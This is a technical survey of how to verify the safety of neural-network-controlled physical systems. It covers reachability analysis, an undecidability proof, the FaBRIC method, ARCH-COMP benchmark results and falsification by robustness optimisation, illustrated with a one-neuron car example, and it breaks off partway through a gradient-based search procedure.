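# Falsification and Theorem Proving for the Safety of Neural Feedback Loops

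## Neural feedback loops and what it means to verify one

A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network. The network reads the system's state, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, which the network then reads again, and the cycle repeats. Researchers study these loops in robotics, aircraft collision avoidance and adaptive cruise control, where a wrong action can kill someone. Successful test runs give little assurance in these settings, so verification aims to prove mathematically that the loop never enters a state its designers have ruled out. The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach. Two alternatives are falsification, which searches for a run that enters a forbidden state, and theorem proving, which derives safety by logical inference.

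Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) use the term "neural feedback loop" in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. Other authors call the same thing a "neural network control system" or a "neural feedback system".

### The parts of a loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and call whatever steers it the controller. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, and the plant's equations of motion, written f, give the next state from the present one and the controller's action. If N is the function that the network computes, a loop that acts in discrete steps obeys

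x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k))),

where k counts the steps. The sequence x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on from one initial state is a trajectory. All the memory in this picture sits in the plant. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, gave an early formal model of this kind, in which the network chooses its action from the current state alone. The whole loop is then a single function from states to states, applied over and over, and a good deal of the difficulty below comes from that repetition.

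A safety question also needs an initial set X₀ of states in which the loop may start, an unsafe set U of states it must avoid, and a horizon, which is the length of time the safety claim covers. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, make the common choice and fix the horizon at T steps of δ seconds each. An unbounded horizon is a stronger requirement and often the one that matters. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, observe that the safety of a cruise controller must not depend on the length of the trip, whereas bounded guarantees tend to cover only seconds.

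Finally, disturbances such as wind or sensor error may affect the loop. Everett and colleagues model noise in both the plant's motion and the measurement that reaches the network. They assume known limits for each but no known distribution. With a disturbance d(k), the next state becomes f(x(k), N(x(k)), d(k)), and one initial state can lead to many trajectories.

### One trajectory against all of them

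A loop is safe up to step T if the state x(k) lies outside U for every x(0) in X₀, every permitted sequence of disturbances and every k from 0 to T. For an unbounded horizon, k ranges over all whole numbers. One counterexample is enough to disprove safety. A counterexample is an initial state in X₀, together with a permitted sequence of disturbances if there are any, whose trajectory enters U within the horizon.

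The initial set is usually a continuum, so safety is a claim about infinitely many trajectories, and no finite number of safe runs can prove it. A counterexample can be given as a single initial state, which anyone can check by running the loop from there.

Falsification searches directly for a counterexample. It runs or simulates the loop from chosen starting states, often scoring how close each run came to a violation (the robustness value). If it finds no counterexample within its search limit, it returns nothing. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry widely uses this kind of sampling because it scales, but that it gives no formal guarantee.

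Reachability analysis estimates the set of states the loop can reach at each step. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the tools compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no state in U at any step up to the horizon, the loop is safe for that long. If it overlaps U, the analysis is inconclusive, because the loop may never reach the states in the overlap.

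Theorem proving returns a proof, which typically rests on an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains X₀ and that the loop never leaves, so the proof can cover unlimited time. When an attempt fails, the loop may be unsafe, or the prover may not have found the right argument.

A method is sound if it never labels an unsafe loop safe, and complete if it gives a definite and correct answer to every question in its class. Falsification is trivially sound because it never labels anything safe, while reachability analysis with over-approximations is sound but incomplete. Claims of soundness or completeness need to specify the system they apply to. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) prove their method sound for a modified aircraft controller that rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, and they warn that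 safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original.

### A car with one neuron

A very small loop is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. A car stands at position p on a straight road with an obstacle at 0, and p ≤ 0 is a crash. Once a second the network reads p and sets the velocity

N(p) = −1.5 max(0, p − 1),

which the car then holds for 1 second. A negative velocity takes the car towards the obstacle. The expression max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the commonest building block in the networks that this field analyses, and the controller here has exactly one of them. The plant is f(p, v) = p + v, with no disturbance.

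If p is above 1, one step moves the car to p − 1.5(p − 1) = 1.5 − 0.5p. If p is at most 1, the velocity is zero and the car stays where it is.

Take the initial set [1, 2.9]. The farthest start, 2.9, leads to 0.05, and every other start leads to some point between 0.05 and 1. After that the car never moves again, so the loop is safe for ever. Now widen the set slightly, to [1, 3.05]. A start at 3 leads to 0, which is a crash, and 3.05 leads to −0.025. Every start from 3 upward crashes in the first second, and p = 3.05 is a perfectly good counterexample. (The car moves at constant speed within each second, so if it is clear of the obstacle at both ends of the second it was clear throughout. In a richer plant a collision can hide between two steps, and a discrete model will miss it.)

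### Why the network alone does not settle the matter

Much of the work on neural network verification concerns open-loop queries, which are questions about the network's inputs and outputs with no plant attached. For example, the car's controller commands zero velocity whenever p is at most 1, and it never commands more than 3.075 units per second when p is in [1, 3.05]. These two properties don't guarantee safety, since the car still crashes when it starts at p = 3.

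No statement about the network alone can settle whether the loop is safe. Suppose the car holds each velocity for half a second instead of a whole one. From p above 1, the next position is then 0.25p + 0.75, which is again above 1, and no start on the safe side of the obstacle ever leads to a crash. The network is the same in both loops, so everything true of it in one is true of it in the other. Yet from 3.05 the half-second loop is safe and the one-second loop is not. An open-loop query can work if somebody first derives it from the plant, and Teuber and colleagues build their theorem-proving method on such queries.

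The same gap exists in ACAS Xu, a full-scale collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses a set of neural networks to compress a very large table of turn advisories. A well-known open-loop property of these networks is that they command a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property does not cover how the aircraft responds or what the networks advise a second later. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop under generous assumptions (perfect sensors, advisories followed instantly, an intruder that only flies straight) and still found near mid-air collisions, usually in less than a minute of computing. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the controller turned it back.

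Closed-loop analysis is also harder because the network's output influences its next input, so any imprecision about the output grows over successive steps. This problem is central to Everett's (2021) tutorial, *Neural Network Verification in Control*.

### A proof that no algorithm settles every loop

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm halts with the right answer in every case when asked whether some start in X₀ ever leads to a given target set. When the target is U, this is the question of whether the loop is unsafe over an unbounded horizon. The problem is undecidable even when the plant does nothing.

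The proof makes a neural feedback loop simulate a two-counter machine, which is about the simplest kind of computer. The machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from it (leaving zero at zero), or jump to another line if the counter is zero. The last line is STOP. A classical result shows that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches STOP.

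The current line ℓ and the counters c₀ and c₁ completely describe the machine at any moment. We use these three numbers as the state of the loop and set the plant to f(x, u) = u, so the network's output becomes the next state. If the network maps each state to the state one instruction later, the loop runs the program.

ReLU neurons can do this. For each line m, the network computes a switch that is 1 when the current line ℓ equals m and 0 otherwise. With h = max(0, ℓ − m + 1), the switch is max(0, h − 2 max(0, h − 1)) for whole-number ℓ. Before line m, h is 0, so the switch is 0. At line m, h is 1 and the subtracted term is 0, so the switch is 1. After line m, the subtracted term is at least as large as h, so the switch is 0 again. The switch feeds a block of neurons for that line's instruction. If the instruction is to add one to c₀, the block outputs c₀ plus the switch and ℓ plus the switch.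 If it is to subtract one, the block outputs max(0, c₀ minus the switch), and the jump takes slightly more arithmetic of the same kind.

All blocks work in parallel, and every block whose switch is off returns the old state. With n instructions before STOP, there are thus n outputs, and n − 1 of them are the old state. The last layer adds all n outputs and subtracts the old state n − 1 times, which leaves the new state. At STOP no switch is on, so the state does not change.

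If the loop starts at (0, 0, 0) and every state on the STOP line counts as unsafe, then the loop is unsafe exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided unbounded safety would therefore also decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

In one three-line program, line 0 adds one to c₀, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if c₁ is zero, and line 2 is STOP. Written as (ℓ, c₀, c₁), the trajectory runs (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on, without ever repeating a state. A simulation could run for a year without settling whether the program ever stops. But a person can notice that c₁ is always zero, so the machine never gets past line 1, which proves safety for all time. Undecidability rules out a mechanical procedure that finds the answer for every loop, but such proofs can still exist for particular loops.

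The proof uses simple networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The initial set is a single state, and only the width of the layers grows with the program. Schilling and Zimmermann also give a version with one hidden layer but more inputs and outputs, in which the loop carries intermediate results from one pass to the next and takes seven passes per instruction. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues had already proved a similar result in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020) by encoding the tape of a Turing machine in two real numbers. In their version, either the plant or the network can do the computation.

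The proof relies on a controller that simulates a counter machine with unbounded counters, and nobody trains a controller to do that. If every number in a loop has finite precision and a bounded range, the loop has finitely many states and its safety is decidable in principle, although there can be far too many states to check in practice. The theorem limits what general-purpose tools can do, but it is not evidence about any particular car or aircraft.

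### What the limit leaves open

For suitable plants, whether the loop can reach the target from X₀ is still semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts when the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. For a single starting state and a plant that can be computed exactly, simulation is such an algorithm. Infinitely many starting states have to be handled as sets. Schilling and Zimmermann show how to do this for plants they call ω-regular, meaning that an automaton reading the binary digits of the numbers involved can check whether the plant goes from a given state and action to a given next state. Every ReLU network also has an automaton of this type. Chaining the two automata gives one for k iterations of the loop, which can be used to test, for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., whether any starting state in X₀ reaches the target.

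These plants include multi-mode linear maps, which switch between finitely many linear rules according to linear conditions and can express the dynamics of adaptive cruise control. The one-neuron car is a trivial example. The procedure finds a crash at k = 1 and halts on [1, 3.05], but it never halts on [1, 2.9], even though two lines of algebra settle that case.

This is fairly good news for falsification. If the plant belongs to the class and a counterexample exists, a systematic search will eventually find it, whereas random sampling is not guaranteed to. But however long the search runs without finding a counterexample, it does not prove that none exists.

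No theorem-proving procedure can halt with a correct proof on every safe loop in the class, because running it alongside the search for counterexamples would decide the undecidable problem of whether a loop is safe. Any fixed, sound system of machine-checkable proofs must therefore leave some safe loops without a proof. The logic that Teuber and colleagues use is only "relatively complete", meaning that it is complete if the truths of a simpler underlying logic are assumed, and no algorithm can list all of those truths. In practice, a person often has to supply the invariant.

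Reachability analysis mostly avoids the theorem by considering only a bounded horizon. Akintunde and colleagues (2020) prove that bounded-horizon questions are decidable when the plant is piecewise linear and has finitely many possible next states at each step. The problem is still at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory, and their upper bound is nondeterministic exponential time. Exact analysis of even a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Everett notes, which is why most tools use over-approximations and give up completeness.

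## Reachability analysis and its inconclusive answers

Over-approximation makes reachability analysis affordable, and it is also the reason the method so often ends without an answer. Starting from R(0) = X₀, a tool gets from the over-approximation R(k) at step k to the next one, R(k+1), in four operations:

1. Enclose the current states in a shape that is cheap to store, such as a box (one interval per state variable).
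2. Bound the network's output over that shape.
3. Push the states and the bounded outputs through the plant's equations, with an allowance for disturbances, and enclose the result.
4. Test the new enclosure against the unsafe set U.

An enclosure that lies entirely inside U proves the loop unsafe, but a partial overlap is inconclusive. If the loop cannot reach any point in the overlap, the apparent violation is a spurious counterexample. In *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober (2025) identifies such false alarms as a central obstacle.

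### How the car loses its proof

The one-neuron car is safe for ever from [1, 2.9]. On that interval the network's velocity runs from 0, at p = 1, to −2.85, at p = 2.9. Plain interval arithmetic adds the two ranges end to end:

[1, 2.9] + [−2.85, 0] = [−1.85, 2.9].

The obstacle is at 0, so the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set after one step and the answer is "unknown". The true set of next positions is [0.05, 1].

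The figure −1.85 comes from adding a velocity of −2.85 to a position of 1, a combination that cannot occur because the network commands −2.85 only at 2.9. This error, called dependency loss, arises because interval addition lets position and velocity vary independently, although position determines velocity. Everett and colleagues find roughly the same shortcut in earlier tools, which first bounded the control and then applied both extremes at every state, even though controllers don't do this except in pathological cases.

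The result is also nearly useless as a warning. The same arithmetic gives [−2.075, 3.05] for the starting interval [1, 3.05], where some starts do crash, and the two computed intervals don't show which loop is safe.

### Bounds that follow the state

Everett and colleagues avoid most of this loss by bounding the network's output with two linear functions of the state instead of two numbers. They take these functions from CROWN, a method that puts one straight line above and one below each neuron's curve and carries the lines through the layers. Substituting them into a linear plant leaves a linear expression in the state alone. If that expression is m·x + n, and the box has centre c and half-widths r, its extreme values over the box are

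m·c + n ± Σ|mᵢ|rᵢ.

On [1, 2.9] the car's neuron is active throughout, so both lines coincide with the network and the next position is 1.5 − 0.5p. With c = 1.95 and r = 0.95, the formula gives 0.525 ± 0.475, or [0.05, 1], which is the exact range of next positions. Since the car stands still everywhere in that interval, one step is enough to prove safety for all time.

Some looseness returns when a set straddles the kink of a ReLU. From [0.5, 2.9], the neuron is off for part of the interval and on for the rest, so no single line fits its whole graph. The upper line has to join the two ends of the graph, while the lower line can follow the active part. The resulting enclosure is [0.05, 1.25], while the true set is [0.05, 1]. The difference is harmless here, but a large network has many such neurons, and wider sets produce more of them.

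In their experiments, Everett and colleagues combined these bounds with splitting the initial set. They report that the resulting enclosures were 5 times less conservative than those of an earlier method based on semidefinite programming and took 150 times less time to compute.

### Splitting, and where it stops helping

Splitting means cutting the initial set into pieces, analysing each separately and taking the union of the results. This helps because narrower pieces have less dependency loss. If a piece of the car's interval runs from a to a + w, plain interval arithmetic puts the next position between 1.5 − 0.5a − 1.5w and 1.5 − 0.5a + w. The top piece, which ends at 2.9, gives the lowest bound, 0.05 − w, so the enclosure clears the obstacle at the first step only if w is below 0.05. With 38 equal pieces, w is exactly 0.05 and the enclosure touches the obstacle, but 39 pieces are enough.

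The bottom piece, which runs from 1 to about 1.049, now causes the difficulty. In reality, every car that starts there stops for good just short of 1, but the intervals can't represent this. At each step the arithmetic pairs the lowest position with the most negative velocity, so the lower bound falls by 1.5w, about 0.073, while the upper bound doesn't change. The lower bound is 0.05 after 13 steps and drops below zero at step 14. The next piece up fails in the same way at step 26.

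Finer splitting at the start only postpones this. A horizon of T steps requires more than 2.85T pieces, so an hour of driving would require over 10,000. Splitting again between steps works much better. If the tool cuts the bottom piece's enclosure at p = 1 after every step, the part at or below 1 stays where it is, and the part above 1 leads back into the same enclosure, [1 − 1.5w, 1 + w]. The set stops growing, which makes it an inductive invariant and proves safety for unlimited time. But a person or a search procedure has to find the right place to cut.

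In one dimension, 39 pieces take little computation. Cutting a six-dimensional initial set into 39 pieces along each axis would make about 3.5 billion boxes, which is why Rober judges splitting a poor fit for plants with many state variables. Everett and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting selectively. Their greedy variant first simulates from random initial states, then repeatedly halves the piece whose enclosure extends furthest beyond the simulated states.

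Besides wide initial sets, looseness also comes from wrapping the result of each step in a fresh box, because the next step's calculation includes the added corners as if they were reachable. This is the wrapping effect, and it compounds over long horizons. A tool can avoid it by analysing several steps as one formula, without boxing the states in between. Researchers call this a symbolic calculation, and the ordinary one-step kind concrete. Symbolic steps are tighter, but the computation they require grows quickly with the number of steps they span.

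Rober's own method, CARV, uses the safety constraint to decide where to refine. It takes concrete steps, which need little computation, and switches to symbolic steps of limited length only where the enclosure would otherwise block the proof. He compares it with three alternatives on a two-dimensional toy plant, a ground robot with three state variables and a quadrotor with six. Splitting verified the toy plant and the robot but not the quadrotor, and took 540 seconds on the robot where CARV took 9. Fully symbolic analysis verified only the toy plant. A fixed schedule of symbolic and concrete steps ran about as fast as CARV but verified none of the three. Rober chose these problems himself, but the results fit the reasoning above that where a tool applies its precision matters as much as how much it has.

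### Propagation and combinatorial encodings

All the methods described so far push a set through the network and then through the plant. Akinwande and colleagues call these propagation methods and distinguish them from combinatorial methods, which express the network and the plant as constraints in an optimisation problem. This is usually a mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for whether each ReLU is on. A solver then finds the largest and smallest values that each state variable can take at the next step.

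This encoding automatically keeps the link between p and N(p) because both appear in the same constraints. Chaining copies of the constraints gives a symbolic calculation over several steps. A nonlinear plant must still be approximated, and Akinwande and colleagues do this by enclosing each nonlinear function in a union of polyhedra. In the worst case, solver time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. Propagation can therefore handle more state variables, while combinatorial encodings give tighter sets on smaller problems.

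### Working backward from the unsafe set

Forward analysis computes where the loop can go from X₀. Backward analysis starts from U and computes which states lead there. If none of those states lies in X₀, the loop is safe.

For the car, this direction is easier. The states that lead to a crash in one step are p ≤ 0 and, as before, p ≥ 3. Going back another step adds no states, because no position below 3 leads to 3 or beyond. The set is therefore complete, and since it does not overlap [1, 2.9], the loop is safe for ever.

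With disturbances, "leads to" can mean that a state may reach a set under some disturbance or that it must reach the set under every disturbance. Suppose a gust can shift the car by up to 0.1 in either direction during the first second. Among starts above 1, the car may crash from 2.8 upward and must crash from 3.2 upward. To prove that the loop avoids U, a tool needs an over-approximation of the states that may reach U. A proof that the loop reaches a goal needs an under-approximation of the states that must reach it, so that every state in the set is certain to arrive.

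Backward steps are hard because a network has no inverse. The car's controller gives velocity zero for every position up to 1, so the position can't be recovered from the velocity alone. Akinwande and colleagues therefore encode the network in its forward direction in a mixed-integer program, require the next state to lie in the target, and solve for the extreme values of the present state. In the first round, the present state is limited only by the plant's whole operating domain, so the approximations are loose. The resulting box then serves as a smaller domain for the next round. The procedure stops when the box's volume shrinks by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds.

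For must-reach sets, the procedure samples points inside that outer box and computes a smaller candidate box from the samples that land in the target. It accepts the candidate only if a forward analysis confirms that every point in it lands in the target.

Over five backward steps on a spacecraft-like attitude control problem, the refined boxes were more than 2,900 times smaller in volume than those of HyBReach-MILP, the previous best tool, and took less time to compute. Part of the difference in volume arose because HyBReach-MILP often hit its limit of 900 seconds per solver call and returned the loose bound it had reached by then.

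### FaBRIC: meeting in the middle

FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification) divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from X₀ and B backward steps from the target. For an avoid property, each forward set must be disjoint from U, and the last one must also contain no state that may reach U within the remaining B steps. For a goal property, the last forward set must lie inside the set of states guaranteed to reach the goal.

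Akinwande and colleagues compared this with forward analysis alone on three plants from the annual competition described below, with retrained controllers of half, equal and double the original number of neurons. The results depend heavily on the plant:

- On TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, forward analysis took 2 to 3 seconds and FaBRIC took 6 to 17. The overhead was larger than the problem.
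- On the unicycle, a simple car model, forward analysis of the largest controller took 2,928 seconds. FaBRIC took 385 for the goal property and 409 for the avoid property, more than 7 times faster on each.
- On attitude control FaBRIC was about 1.7 times faster for the avoid property and 1.2 to 1.5 times slower for the goal property.

The per-property ratios overstate FaBRIC's advantage, since one forward run checks both properties and FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. For both properties together, FaBRIC is two to four times faster than forward analysis on the unicycle, but takes up to twice as long on attitude control. Akinwande and colleagues also chose the division of steps by hand (47 forward and 3 backward for the unicycle) and leave automating it to future work. FaBRIC makes some hard problems faster to solve, but a user can't yet tell in advance which ones.

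### What current tools settle

The broadest evidence on reachability tools comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition whose organisers compare tools without ranking them. For the category on neural feedback loops, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four propagation-based tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) on 12 benchmarks, all on the same server. Several benchmarks have more than one instance, where each instance pairs one controller with one requirement and one initial set.

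| Benchmark | State variables | Network (hidden layers × neurons) | Horizon | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | verified |
| TORA | 4 | 3 layers; 20 neurons each in two of three controllers | 5 or 20 s | all three instances verified |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | verified |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 3, plus the last advisory | nine networks, 5 × 20 | 10 s | three verified, five falsified |
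| Single pendulum | 2 | not given | 1 s | verified |
| Double pendulum | 4 | not given | 0.4 or 1 s | one verified, one falsified |
| Airplane | 12 | not given | 2 s | falsified |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | open |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | both instances verified |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not given | 10 s | open for the full initial set |

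The table reports outcomes that at least one tool reached when analysing the loop as specified. By that measure, the tools settled 21 of 23 instances, verifying 14 and falsifying 7. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, and the time horizons are at most 40 seconds.

Individual tools did less well than the group. The counts below cover only the instances that each tool reported.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | Longest run |
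|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (2026) | 14 | 7 | 2 | 412 s |
| CROWN-Reach (2026) | 14 | 7 | 1 | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach (2026) | 11 | 4 | 2 | 825 s |
| immrax (2026) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 33 s |
| NNV (2025 only) | 9 | 6 | 0 | 405 s |

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmarks and hardware as the 2026 report, and the four returning tools have the same counts in both years. NNV, which took part only in 2025, has 15 listed results and left every other benchmark unknown because its enclosures were too loose. The main change in 2026 was speed. After a rewrite of its numerical libraries, JuliaReach verified the double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40 and one TORA instance in 66 seconds instead of 232, though it became a little slower on several other instances.

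Some of the "verified" entries cover only a restricted version of the problem. CORA verifies the cart-pole, but only for an initial set cut to 40% of its width in each dimension. In VerticalCAS, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after most advisories, but the tools fix one rule for choosing. With the middle acceleration, the instance that starts at a climb rate of −22.5 is verified. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, the same start ends in a near mid-air collision.

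immrax analyses a different loop altogether. Its network reads the state continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each action until the next sample. It finds the single pendulum in violation where the other tools verify it, and both answers can be right. (On attitude control Sasaki and colleagues contradict themselves: their table lists immrax's result as falsified and their text describes it as verified.)

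### What makes an instance hard

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12, in 33 seconds, but no tool has solved docking, which has 4. Simulated docking runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows rapidly over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the docking requirement, which limits speed by a nonlinear function of distance. They attribute the difficulty of the cart-pole to its control rate. A new action every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds means 500 passes through the network, each of which can make the enclosure looser, and the pole must end up within 0.001 of its target.

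Which instances are easy also depends on the tool. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour to verify the quadrotor, and JuliaReach could verify it only from an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. On the double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown" after 6 seconds, while CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds with 225 pieces. An "unknown" from one tool is therefore weak evidence about the loop, and trying another tool is often more useful than giving the first one more time.

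How the controller was trained can matter more than either. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained in the usual way on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2 seconds. JuliaReach verified only the second.

### How a reachability tool shows a violation

An overlap with U does not prove a violation, so the tools need another way to justify "falsified". Most shrink the initial set until the enclosure is no longer ambiguous. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the requirement, it repeats that run with reachability analysis to rule out numerical error. JuliaReach picks a single initial point and encloses the trajectory from there. In 2025, NNV showed the airplane's violation by computing reachable sets from a small part of the initial region. Sets that start small have a good chance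 of falling wholly outside the permitted region, which proves a violation.

CROWN-Reach uses a sampling-based search and reports the simulated trajectory without an enclosure around it. For a continuous-time plant, the reported violation is therefore subject to the simulator's rounding and integration errors. In both cases, the violation comes from a particular chosen or sampled run. Finding it does not require the over-approximation of the full initial set, which takes most of the computing time elsewhere.

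## Searching for a counterexample trajectory

Falsification keeps the simulated run and drops the over-approximation altogether. It treats the hunt for a counterexample as an optimisation problem:

1. Choose the search variables, which are the quantities the tool may vary: the initial state and any disturbances.
2. Turn the safety requirement into a robustness value, a number that is positive when a trajectory satisfies the requirement and gets smaller as the trajectory comes closer to a violation.
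3. Run the loop, compute the robustness value, and use it to pick the next setting of the search variables.
4. Stop when the robustness value is zero or below, or when the budget of runs is spent.

For the one-neuron car on [1, 3.05], the only search variable is the starting position p. The car is nearest the obstacle after one second and then stands still, so its position at that moment, 1.5 − 0.5p, can serve as the robustness value. This value is 0.5 for p = 2 and −0.025 for p = 3.05.

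Search methods differ mainly in step 3, and in how much of the system they need to know.

### Choosing what to vary

Unlike an initial state, which is a short list of numbers, a disturbance is a signal with a value at every moment. Most tools describe the signal with a finite number of parameters, for example by holding it constant over fixed intervals. A 40-second signal then takes 8 numbers with 5-second intervals and 200 with 0.2-second intervals.

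Describing the disturbance with fewer numbers makes the search easier, but the search can then miss violations. If a counterexample requires the disturbance to change twice a second, a search that changes it only every 5 seconds cannot find that counterexample, however long it runs. Choosing the intervals well usually takes some understanding of the plant.

The tools also clip every proposed value to its permitted range, so that any violation they find counts as a counterexample.

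### From a requirement to a number

Falsification tools usually take the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. Its simplest statements are inequalities such as p > 0, and its operators combine these into longer ones. The following rules for the robustness value are the ones used by Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*:

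- An inequality μ(x) > 0 has the robustness μ(x(t)) at time t, so p > 0 simply scores p.
- "Not A" has the robustness of A with the sign reversed.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two robustness values.
- "A or B" has the larger of the two.
- "Always A", over a time interval, has the smallest robustness that A has at any time in the interval.
- "Eventually A", over a time interval, has the largest.

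A further operator, "until", combines the same minima and maxima. A trajectory satisfies the requirement when the final number is above zero.

Suppose that over three seconds the car must always stay clear of the obstacle and eventually come within 1 unit of it. Starting from 2.5, its positions are 2.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The score for "always p > 0" is the smallest of these, 0.25. The score for "eventually 1 − p > 0" is the largest value of 1 − p, which is 0.75. The score for the whole requirement is the smaller of the two, so this start satisfies it with a margin of 0.25 units.

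Operators can also be nested. A typical settling requirement is "always, if the position is off target, then eventually within 2 seconds it will always be on target for 1 second". The rules above also cover this requirement, because "if A then B" is short for "not A or B".

### Mixed units, minima and maxima

The rules compare numbers without regard to their units. Suppose a vehicle must keep its distance from an obstacle above zero and its engine speed below 6,000 revolutions per minute. At a distance of 5 metres and an engine speed of 5,900 revolutions per minute, the margins are 5 and 100, and the rule for "and" returns the smaller one, 5. The search therefore tries to reduce the distance, even though the engine speed is within 2% of its limit. If an engineer enters the same distance in millimetres, the margins become 5,000 and 100, and the search tries to raise the engine speed instead.

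Falsification researchers call this the scale problem. Dividing each margin by a typical size for that quantity helps, but someone has to choose the sizes. The tool ForeSee uses a tree search to work through the parts of the requirement instead of relying on a single combined number.

Minima and maxima complicate the search even when all the inequalities use the same units. The minimum over a trajectory depends on one inequality at one instant, so small changes elsewhere don't affect it. When the worst instant changes, the robustness value has a kink, where its derivative is undefined.

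A common remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth formula:

min(a₁, ..., aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) log(e^(−ka₁) + ... + e^(−kaₘ)).

The result is at most log(m)/k below the true minimum, so a larger k makes it more accurate. When the car starts at 2, its positions over three seconds are 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the true minimum is 0.5. With k = 20 the formula gives 0.45. With k = 2 it gives −0.06, which would count as a crash although the car stops half a unit short of the obstacle. But a large k also brings back the sharp bends that make the problem hard to optimise. Kötz and colleagues use k = 2 and check every candidate on the actual system.

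### Random sampling

Random sampling requires no knowledge of the system beyond how to run it. The tool draws the search variables at random from their permitted ranges, runs the loop, and repeats. The robustness value ranks the runs but does not influence the next draw.

On the car, starts from 3 to 3.05 crash, which is 0.05 of an interval 2.05 wide. About one draw in 41 finds a crash. That is cheap here, but the share of bad starts can shrink very quickly as the number of search variables grows. (What a run of safe samples does tell an engineer is a matter of statistics, which the next section takes up.)

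A variant that needs little computation randomly picks the upper or lower limit for each interval of the disturbance signal. On the car, this would find the crash at 3.05 in half of all draws. Kötz and colleagues use it for their first experiment because it often finds violations of simple requirements immediately.

Extreme values are not always the worst, though. The steam condenser described below stays within its limits when the steam flow is held constant at either end of its range, but it has violations that occur only when the flow varies.

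### Black-box global optimisation

A black-box optimiser uses earlier robustness values to choose the next point to test, without any information about the inside of the loop. Simulated annealing, a common choice, tests a point near the current one. It always moves there if the robustness value is lower, and sometimes even if it is higher, so that it can escape a local minimum that isn't a counterexample.

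Bayesian optimisation suits loops that take a long time to run. After a few runs it fits a probabilistic model that predicts the robustness value for any setting of the search variables and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs the loop at a setting where the predicted value is low or the uncertainty is high, adds the result to the model, and repeats. It makes better use of each run than annealing does but works poorly with many search variables, as Kötz and colleagues point out. It also reduces a whole trajectory to one number and discards everything else the run revealed about how the plant moves.

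### Gradients through plant and network

If the plant and the network are differentiable, the chain rule gives the direction in which to move the starting state. When the car's position p is above 1, changing p affects the next position directly, with slope 1, and through the velocity the network outputs, with slope −1.5. The total slope is −0.5, which is also the derivative of the robustness value.

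Gradient descent moves against this slope. With a step size of 1, each step adds 0.5 to p:

| Start p | Robustness 1.5 − 0.5p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 3.05 | −0.025 |

The last step would have gone to 3.5, but clipping to the initial set reduces it to 3.05. The trajectory starting at 3 already crashes, so a search that stops at zero needs only three runs. The fourth run gives a violation that is less sensitive to rounding.

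Over many time steps, the slopes multiply. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, worked out a continuous-time version that also adjusts a disturbance signal w(t). It gets round the kinks by fixing on the moment that determines the robustness value:

1. Simulate the loop. Find the critical time t*, at which the trajectory comes closest to a violation, and the nearest violating point z*.
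2. Linearise the whole loop, network included, at sample times along the trajectory. This gives a matrix A(t) for the effect of the state on its own rate of change and a matrix B(t) for the effect of the disturbance.
3. Set λ(t*) = x(t*) − z* and solve dλ/dt = −Aᵀλ backward in time to 0. At each moment, λ shows how a small change in the state would alter the final distance to z*.
4. Change the initial state by −hλ(0) and the disturbance by −hBᵀλ(t), where h is the step size, and clip both to their permitted ranges.
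5. Simulate again. If the robustness value went down, increase h and continue from the new trajectory. If it didn't, reduce h and retry.

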